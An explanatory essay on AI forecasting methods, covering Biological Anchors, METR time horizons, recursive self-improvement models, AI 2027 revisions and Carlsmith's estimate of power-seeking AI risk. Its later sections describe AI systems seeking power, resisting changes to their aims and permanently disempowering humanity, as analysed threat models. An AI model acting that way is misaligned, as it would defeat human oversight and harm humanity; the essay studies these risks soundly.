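# Using grand theoretical frameworks in AI forecasting and risk estimation

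## What a broad framework is and why forecasters disagree about using one

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how likely it is to do serious harm. Forecasters mostly share the same evidence, such as test scores, figures for spending on chips and company announcements, yet their dates are decades apart and their estimates of the danger differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human team checked, attributes part of the gap to definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, which seems odd and shows how much the wording matters.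 But forecasters still disagree when they have the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the theory that each person brings to the evidence. For example, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, argued in writing about GPT-3 (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). OpenAI had released this language model in 2020, and neither disputed what it could do. Ngo thought its passable sentences about advanced science might already compare well with what a person of low ability could produce, and he expected AI to overtake such people at research well before it became fully general. Yudkowsky thought the model was remixing text, which he considered no more relevant to scientific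 talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. When Ngo asked him to imagine a successor that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, Yudkowsky answered that a system could do this by repeating points it had found online and still have no ability to do science.

The two readings reflected different views of how progress works. Yudkowsky expected sudden changes at thresholds, as when communication or culture transformed the prospects of one species of ape. Ngo expected smoother progress because people would do what AI could not yet do. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's position made it harder to find a test on which they would predict different results.

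### Frameworks, trends, base rates and models

A framework is a broad theory meant to explain AI progress or AI risk in general, from which people derive many separate predictions. For example, the theory that all technology accelerates has consequences for chips, medicine and minds. A theory of why one chip design beats another is too narrow to count as a framework.

Forecasters also use tools that look more modest. One is the fitted trend, a curve through past measurements. The research organisation METR, for instance, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is slightly more than tripling each year. Another tool is the base rate, a count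 of how often something happened in similar cases. A third is the formal model, which links several quantities with equations. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, for example, dates the arrival of advanced AI by estimating when developers will be able to afford an amount of computation based on estimates of how much the human brain performs.

All of these tools rely on some theory. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will persist and that the measured quantity tracks the ability that matters. A base rate depends on a judgement about which cases are alike. Cotra's model assumes that brain-sized computation leads to human-level AI, which Sarma and colleagues point out nobody has demonstrated. A framework differs from these tools in how widely it applies, and the difference is clearest when a trend breaks.

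The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. By his estimate, that figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil then predicted that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 but that computing would keep accelerating. He could not have derived this prediction from the fitted trend alone, and based it on his theory that a new method takes over whenever an old one runs out.

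The same essay shows how much a framework's headline figures can depend on small choices. Kurzweil held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that people would see a century of progress at the 2001 rate in 25 years. His sum works if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. Ten years at double the 2001 rate make 20, ten at four times make 40, and five at eight times make another 40. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the same 25 years contain about 67 years of progress, which is a third less but still a startling prediction.

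### Six frameworks

In Kurzweil's framework, accelerating returns, progress speeds up because people use the tools of one stage to build the next. The acceleration itself increases because success attracts more resources. He traces this pattern from the first cells to the computer and extends it to a future "Singularity", a period of change so fast that people without enhanced minds could not follow it.

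The intelligence explosion is an older and narrower idea. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed the later form of this argument in an earlier session of their exchange. Ngo objected that such arguments get messier in the real world, where AI may well have made substantial progress before any system can rebuild itself.

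In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated a superintelligent machine as an agent that plans effectively towards a goal. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and resist changes to its aims. A forecaster who accepts this will consider a highly capable machine dangerous unless its builders give it the right goal.

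Two other authors disputed the form that advanced AI would take. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains made by scanning them, would come first. Because emulations would be cheap to copy, he applied ordinary economics to a workforce that could be expanded at will. He concluded that wages would be close to the cost of the hardware and that the economy would double every month or so. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each for a bounded task, including the task of developing better AI. Such a collection could surpass people at everything without containing any single agent with long-term goals of its own.

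The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology. They expect its effects to spread as fast as firms, regulators and workers adapt, as happened with electricity. Sarma and colleagues place this view among the "economic skeptics" and note that it is compatible with the technology itself arriving early. For example, someone can expect a machine that matches human experts within a few years and still expect the economy to take decades to change.

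Not all of these six conflict with one another. Good's argument is about the speed of AI progress and Bostrom's is about an AI's goals, and many people accept both. But Bostrom's argument requires a unified agent and Drexler's picture doesn't have one, so a forecaster who switches between them has to revise most of her risk estimates.

### Inside and outside views

Forecasters use frameworks in two ways, which psychologists of judgement call the inside view and the outside view. An inside view is an estimate built from the causal details of the case at hand. An outside view ignores most of those details and is based on how similar cases turned out.

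Suppose that a team publishes a difficult new test for AI systems, and that a forecaster wants the chance that some system will come close to a perfect score within two years. For an inside view she would study which problems the current systems fail, why they fail them, and what the laboratories are training next. For an outside view she would look up earlier tests. If 14 out of 20 fell within two years, her base rate is 70 percent. The 20 tests are her reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as similar to the present one. She could reasonably narrow it. Perhaps only eight of the 20 were the work of specialists who set out to make them hard, and only three of those eight fell in time; the base rate is then 38 percent. (The numbers are invented, though Sarma and colleagues do report that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years.)

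When forecasts can be tested, a forecaster can try several reference classes and compare the results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, has no obvious reference class. Sarma and colleagues mention two very different precedents for the spread of AI. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity arrived two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months. Forecasters who see AI as a normal technology will choose electricity as the precedent, while those who think capable AI could help to organise its own adoption will consider electricity a poor guide. Kurzweil's reference class covers the whole history of life. So an outside view, though it seems neutral, may depend on a framework that the forecaster never mentions.

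### How to score a forecast

Good forecasters have two separate skills. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match how often events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

The Brier score combines both in one number. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all the questions is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squares for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

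Here are three imaginary forecasters on five yes-or-no questions. The squared gap stands in brackets after each probability.

| Question | Did it happen? | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
| 2 | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 70% (0.09) | 95% (0.0025) |
| 3 | No | 60% (0.36) | 30% (0.09) | 5% (0.0025) |
| 4 | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 60% (0.16) | 5% (0.9025) |
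| 5 | No | 60% (0.36) | 20% (0.04) | 5% (0.0025) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.084** | **0.1825** |

Ana's calibration is perfect, since she said 60 percent each time and three of the five events happened. But her forecasts have no discrimination, and her score is barely better than a coin flip's. Ben is never very sure, but he leans the right way every time and easily gets the best score. Carla got four questions almost exactly right, and a single confident mistake accounts for nearly all of her penalty. A second mistake of the same size would have taken her score to 0.36, much worse than a coin flip's.

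A forecaster who relies on a broad framework is in Carla's position. She derives every answer from one theory, so she tends to be confident and her errors tend to occur together. If the theory is right, she beats Ben. Five questions are too few to show whether it is right. They are also too few to judge anyone's calibration, which takes at least dozens of resolved questions and preferably hundreds.

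Superforecasters are forecasters whom tournament organisers selected for top accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. They are usually generalists, while specialists have professional or research expertise in the subject of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that on well-specified questions, the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts. Neither group has a Brier score for the arrival of AGI, however, and Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration over short periods does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent.

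### Study, inform or determine

People who argue about frameworks often have different questions in mind. Some are asking whether a forecaster should study them, others whether they should inform her estimate, and others whether any one of them should determine it.

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of AGI by a given year. She estimates 40 percent from a trend, 10 percent from a base rate, and 90 percent from Good's intelligence explosion argument taken at face value. She might study Good's argument closely, learn from it to watch for AI systems that do AI research, and still leave it out of the number. If she then gives the trend twice the weight of the base rate, her estimate is 30 percent. She might instead let the argument inform the estimate, giving it a quarter of the weight, the base rate a quarter and the trend half, which yields 45 percent. Or she might let the argument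 determine the estimate and answer 90 percent. Her evidence is the same in all three cases. Hardly anyone objects to studying frameworks, but forecasters disagree about whether a framework should move the estimate from 30 to 45 percent, and they disagree much more about whether it should move it to 90.

Sceptics think that the world contains more detail than any theory can hold, and that a theory will fail at whichever detail its author left out. The *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, which a professional forecaster adapted from a talk in 2024, takes its title from a difficulty in Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The method only moves probability among hypotheses a person has already thought of, so if the true one is missing, no amount of evidence will raise it. On this view, a forecaster should hold frameworks loosely, watch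 events closely for possibilities that no theory included, and be ready to react fast when surprised. She should also state the limits of each model, such as that an estimate of Joe Biden's chances of winning the 2024 election assumed he would face Donald Trump. Sceptics also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) summarised his finding that political experts who draw on many partial ideas and hold each loosely (foxes) forecast better than those who explain most events through one big idea (hedgehogs).

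Defenders of frameworks reply that everybody forecasts with a theory, and that unstated theories are usually worse. Kurzweil complained that other forecasters extrapolated the pace of recent years without noticing that they were making an assumption. Machines more capable than people have no past cases, so any base rate for them depends on someone's opinion about what they resemble, and extrapolating a trend predicts only more of what the trend already measures. Yudkowsky argues in Ngo and Yudkowsky that complicated systems tend to have thresholds hidden among their smooth curves. If he is right, a forecaster who trusts the curves will be caught out by a threshold. Some theories are also well enough established to settle a question without a study of the details. An engineer who understands thermodynamics can reject a perpetual-motion machine without inspecting it, and would gain nothing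 by averaging that verdict with the inventor's. Anyone who believes that a theory of AI has reached that standard will think it a mistake to give the theory only a quarter of the weight in a forecast.

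## How frameworks enter estimates of when advanced AI will arrive

Most forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by building a model from measurements, such as spending on chips and test scores, and use broad theory only where no measurement exists. The theory may determine only one exponent or what counts as advanced AI, but it can still move the estimated date by years or decades.

### Biological anchors

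Cotra wrote Biological Anchors for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from AI. She forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the term in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

In her model, what developers can afford is a product of three numbers:

effective compute = spending on one training run × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

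Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations are needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles if researchers find a way to reach the same level with half as many.

Cotra did not know how much effective compute a transformative AI would require, so she spread her probability over a very wide range of amounts. Her chance of transformative AI by a given year was the share of that probability on amounts she expected developers to be able to afford by then. If she had put 30 percent on requirements below 10³⁰ operations and expected developers to be able to afford that many in 2040, her estimate for 2040 would have been 30 percent.

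The range came from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Computation required | What the anchor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations | A machine can learn roughly as efficiently as a child |
| Neural network (three versions) | What it takes to train a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, on tasks lasting seconds, hours or years | A brain-sized network can do what a brain does, and training costs rise with network size and task length |
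| Genome | What it takes to train a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | The genome's size indicates how much a learning system has to get right |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations | A search as large as evolution's would be enough |

Cotra gave the three neural-network versions a combined 65 percent of the weight and reserved 10 percent in case every anchor was too low. She had no data that could determine these weights, so she based them on a theory that the brain's size is a good guide to what a machine needs, even though engineers build machines very differently.

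Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks much too late to most people who follow the subject. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces the error mainly to growth rates. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computation. However, she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30 percent a year, and Epoch's estimate was 200 percent. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

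A simplified version of the sum shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance that the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year covers it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in under 12. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected the growth in spending to slow.)

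The 30 percent was only partly a measurement. Cotra based it mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She then lowered that figure, reasoning that large groups of researchers had optimised directly for such narrow tests, and that nobody could do the same for a transformative AI that did not exist yet. She also thought that such an AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments are sensible but theoretical, and they add more than three years in the simplified sum. Even the unadjusted figure was much too low. Later research found that estimates of algorithmic progress vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task.

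Cotra had told readers she spent the least time on this part of the model. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist noticed this and argued that an elaborate-looking model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He thought the crucial number was Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered key quantities as single values instead of ranges. This made the whole model overconfident, so it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median in a typical forecast today.

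The anchors had attracted most of the criticism but mattered less than expected. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human-sized brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes the estimate, because the high and low anchors cancel out. That cancellation depends on the weights Cotra chose. Someone who accepted only the lifetime anchor or only the evolution anchor would have got a very different date, because the two are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap would take about 31 years at the growth rate she expected and about 17 years at the rate that occurred.

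In 2021, Yudkowsky raised objections to the report that better growth rates would not have resolved. According to Alexander's earlier essay, he thought that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all, that sudden changes of method were more realistic than gradual gains in efficiency, and that Cotra's date was too late. In 2026, Alexander judged that no such change of method had made the model's quantities useless, and that progress had mostly been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late. He had reasoned that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would look hard for better ones and find them, and that advanced AI would arrive earlier in both cases. Forecasters deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky's framework should consider both that he did better than Cotra on the date and that he has so far done worse on how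 progress would happen.

The model can also give a much earlier date. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches the current mood, but that is weak support because the mood could be wrong. The data from 2020 to 2025 tested the growth rates, but not whether brain-sized computation is enough for human-level AI. Alexander can't tell whether the averaged anchors gave a plausible date because the method was good or by luck.

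### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizons let a forecaster estimate when advanced AI will arrive without reference to the brain. To measure a system's horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the time skilled people need for a task to the chance that the system completes it. A forecaster can plot the horizons of successive systems, extend the line, and see when it crosses the task length she treats as the threshold for advanced AI.

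METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, 131 days for those released since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

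Suppose the threshold is 2,000 hours, about one working year. Reaching it from 16 hours takes about seven doublings, since 16 × 2⁷ is 2,048. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at seven.

The doubling time could also change along the way. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the last, the total for *n* doublings is

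4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Seven doublings take about 21 months. The total stays below 40 months no matter how many doublings are added, so the horizon passes every finite length before month 40. A forecaster could just as easily assume that each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before.

| Time per doubling | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
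|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 | April 2030 |
| 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 38 | May 2029 |
| 4 months | 28 | July 2028 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 21 | December 2027 |

The last three rows start from the same measurement and the same current speed and differ only in the shape of the curve. These shapes are hard to distinguish using recent measurements. The constant trend completes three doublings at month 12, and the accelerating trend does so just before month 11, about five weeks earlier. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its method, and the fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. At four months per doubling, a 20 percent cut equals more than five weeks of progress.

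So the shape of the curve has to come from an argument. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, argued for acceleration. Someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from an hour to two hours may require planning and error-correction that weren't needed before. Besides, an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards somewhere before that point. But long projects also give developers little training data and slow feedback, which could make each doubling harder than the last. The arguments on both sides are plausible, but none of them yields the figure of 10 percent.

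The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave much of its probability to the version in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argued that this accelerating curve had little evidence behind it, fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and gave an answer that barely depended on how capable current systems were. The last point is serious because, under the formula above, a horizon that starts at one second, far below what any current system can do, still reaches 2,000 hours in about 36 months on the accelerating curve. Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of more than 50,000 delays the result by only 16 months, compared with more than five years on the constant trend.

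Lifland replied for the authors. He accepted several of the technical criticisms and corrected the model, but still thought acceleration was more likely than titotal allowed. He also defended the modelling itself, arguing that a model, even one with disputed numbers, lets readers see the reasoning behind a forecast, which a bare opinion doesn't. This is a fair defence of publishing the model but a weaker defence of the date. Titotal's main complaint was that readers would take the date as a result of research when it came mostly from an assumption.

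Forecasters also have to choose what horizon counts as the finishing line. According to Alexander, *AI 2027* guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to begin seriously improving itself. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach three months of work, about 500 hours, in five doublings, or 20 months. Reaching a 40-year career of 80,000 hours would take 49 months. The choice of success rate matters as much. On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025). If that gap of nearly three and a half doublings stays the same, a forecaster who requires 80 percent success will predict a date about 14 months later than one who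 requires 50 percent. Neither rate is obviously the right one, because a firm can check and repeat cheap work but may not tolerate one failure in five when the work is expensive.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set of tasks contains too few long ones. It therefore can't measure any step of the example from 16 to 2,000 hours well. By contrast, Cotra's critics could at least check her growth rates a few years later. Until METR or someone else builds a set of much longer tasks, nobody can tell which row of the table matches actual progress.

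### AI that speeds up AI research

In both of these models, people do the research. If AI systems take over a growing part of it, growth rates and doubling times will depend on how good the systems already are. This is Good's intelligence explosion in a form that one can put numbers into. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do this with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, and hold the number of researchers and computers fixed. In its simplest form:

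improvement in *A* per year = *k* × *A*^φ

Here *k* is a constant, and φ is the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when *A* rises by 1 percent. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × *A*^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

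Small differences in φ greatly change how fast *A* grows. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that would multiply it by 2.7 each year if it held steady. After four years *A* is 19 if φ is 0.8, 55 if φ is 1, and 3,125 if φ is 1.2. With φ at 1.2, *A* becomes infinite at the end of the fifth year, which no real quantity would do. Cunningham and colleagues expect φ to fall as some input runs short, so even a true acceleration might be temporary.

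In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. AI is different in that its products can help with the research. Its φ therefore has two parts. One is the usual effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. The other is a loop in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product that must exceed 1:

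return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of tests, and the third factor is then about 6.5. The middle factor would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

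There is very little evidence on the true figure. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since the benefit was roughly nil, so the gain works out at about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and add that engineers' work is only one part of research. But they also think the figure has been rising.

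The result is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The paper also cites a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that replaces the threefold figure and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent is enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The theory identifies the right quantity to measure, but the measurements are not yet good enough to show whether it is above or below 1.

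The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is more confident that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that less than a doubling would be enough, so even people who agree on the theory disagree widely about the size of the gap. Naam's main reason is that returns diminish at every step, which he thinks would still be true if AI did all the research and coding. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he extends the argument to large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solved many problems faster but added little ability to solve harder ones, and the gains shrank far more quickly than models of an intelligence explosion assume. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated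 AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

Others reach similar conclusions through different arguments. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* expects AI to become central to its own development, but with friction keeping progress closer to linear than exponential. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

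One of the arguments Smith lists from Naam is that there was no sign yet of faster progress. New evidence in November 2026 made this argument out of date. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with access to unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

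Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of METR's doubts about these figures. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

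Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may not be self-sustaining. Suppose each gain in efficiency leads, through more capable AI, to a further gain half as large. The later gains would be a half, a quarter and an eighth of the first, and so on, and the total would approach twice the original gain. Progress that comes from growing budgets and staff would then run at about twice the speed it would have had without AI's help, and would stay there. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the product at about 0.56, which by this crude calculation means the speed would settle at a little over twice what it would have been. With a product of 1 or more, the speed would never settle. METR's finding fits a product below 1, but it also fits the early stages of growth with a product of 1 or more. Only a pace that kept rising as the models improved would distinguish the second case from the first, and a single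 year of data can't show that.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, uses all of this material. In particular, it tracks two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher that could take over AI research and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI that could automate all white-collar work.

In December 2025 the project replaced the timeline model that titotal had criticised. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) quotes a November 2026 update in which Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All of the project's forecasters considered 2027 the likely year if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the probability of a Top-Expert-Dominating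 AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason. Lifland wrote that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. Tests and other indicators had also accelerated when the team had expected them to slow down, if anything; Kokotajlo had given this about a 4 percent chance. A forecaster should change her estimate a great deal after an observation that she considered so unlikely, and it is to the project's credit that its members did so in public. (How the scenario's specific predictions have fared is a separate question.)

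The size of the change still depends on theory. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026. Using that measurement to date the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher requires assumptions about how the speed-up will grow and whether AI will soon acquire what the team calls research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. According to the same newsletter post, many people see taste as the main reason that AI research still needs humans. The post favors shorter timelines but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

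A forecaster's prior beliefs also matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), from the same newsletter, notes that Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one model and about 1.7 times for another. Someone who had taken those reports at face value had little reason to move her date when METR arrived at 1.9. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. He was about right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range, but he has a lot to revise if it is near the middle.

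## How frameworks enter estimates of AI catastrophe

Knowing when advanced AI will arrive isn't enough to estimate how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so they rely on theory in two main ways. Some break the catastrophe into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. Others decide what kind of thing AI is, such as a new technology or a new species, and start from what happened when earlier things of that kind appeared.

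### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power would let them do.

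| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
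| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent. If such systems become feasible by 2070, his figures imply a risk of about 8 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. He claimed little precision. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he said his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

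Carlsmith's estimate relies heavily on two broad theories. One is that useful AI will be goal-directed, which supports his second premise. His main reason is that many valuable tasks seem to need a system that plans and understands its situation. He leaves a 20 percent chance that developers will manage without such a system, for example by combining many specialised ones, as in Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services.

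The other theory is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek power. Premises 3 to 5 depend on it. Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players at hide and seek. The players learned to grab and lock movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI had rewarded them only for hiding or finding. But this was a small simulation, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning was going on. The theory also describes only an incentive, so a forecaster still has to judge how often real systems would act on it and whether people would stop them.

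Changing only premises 2 and 3 in Carlsmith's estimate shows how much the theories matter. With invented figures for those premises, a follower of Drexler who gives the second 20 percent gets a total of 1.3 percent, while a follower of Bostrom who gives the second 95 percent and the third 90 percent gets about 14 percent. Their risk estimates differ tenfold even if they agree on when advanced AI will arrive and how well people would respond to a disaster.

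Carlsmith could have chosen different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to his, lists situational awareness as a separate precondition, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use. Carlsmith also had two doubts about the whole argument: detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

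### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, later asked a group of them to review the report. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The superforecasters worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
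| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

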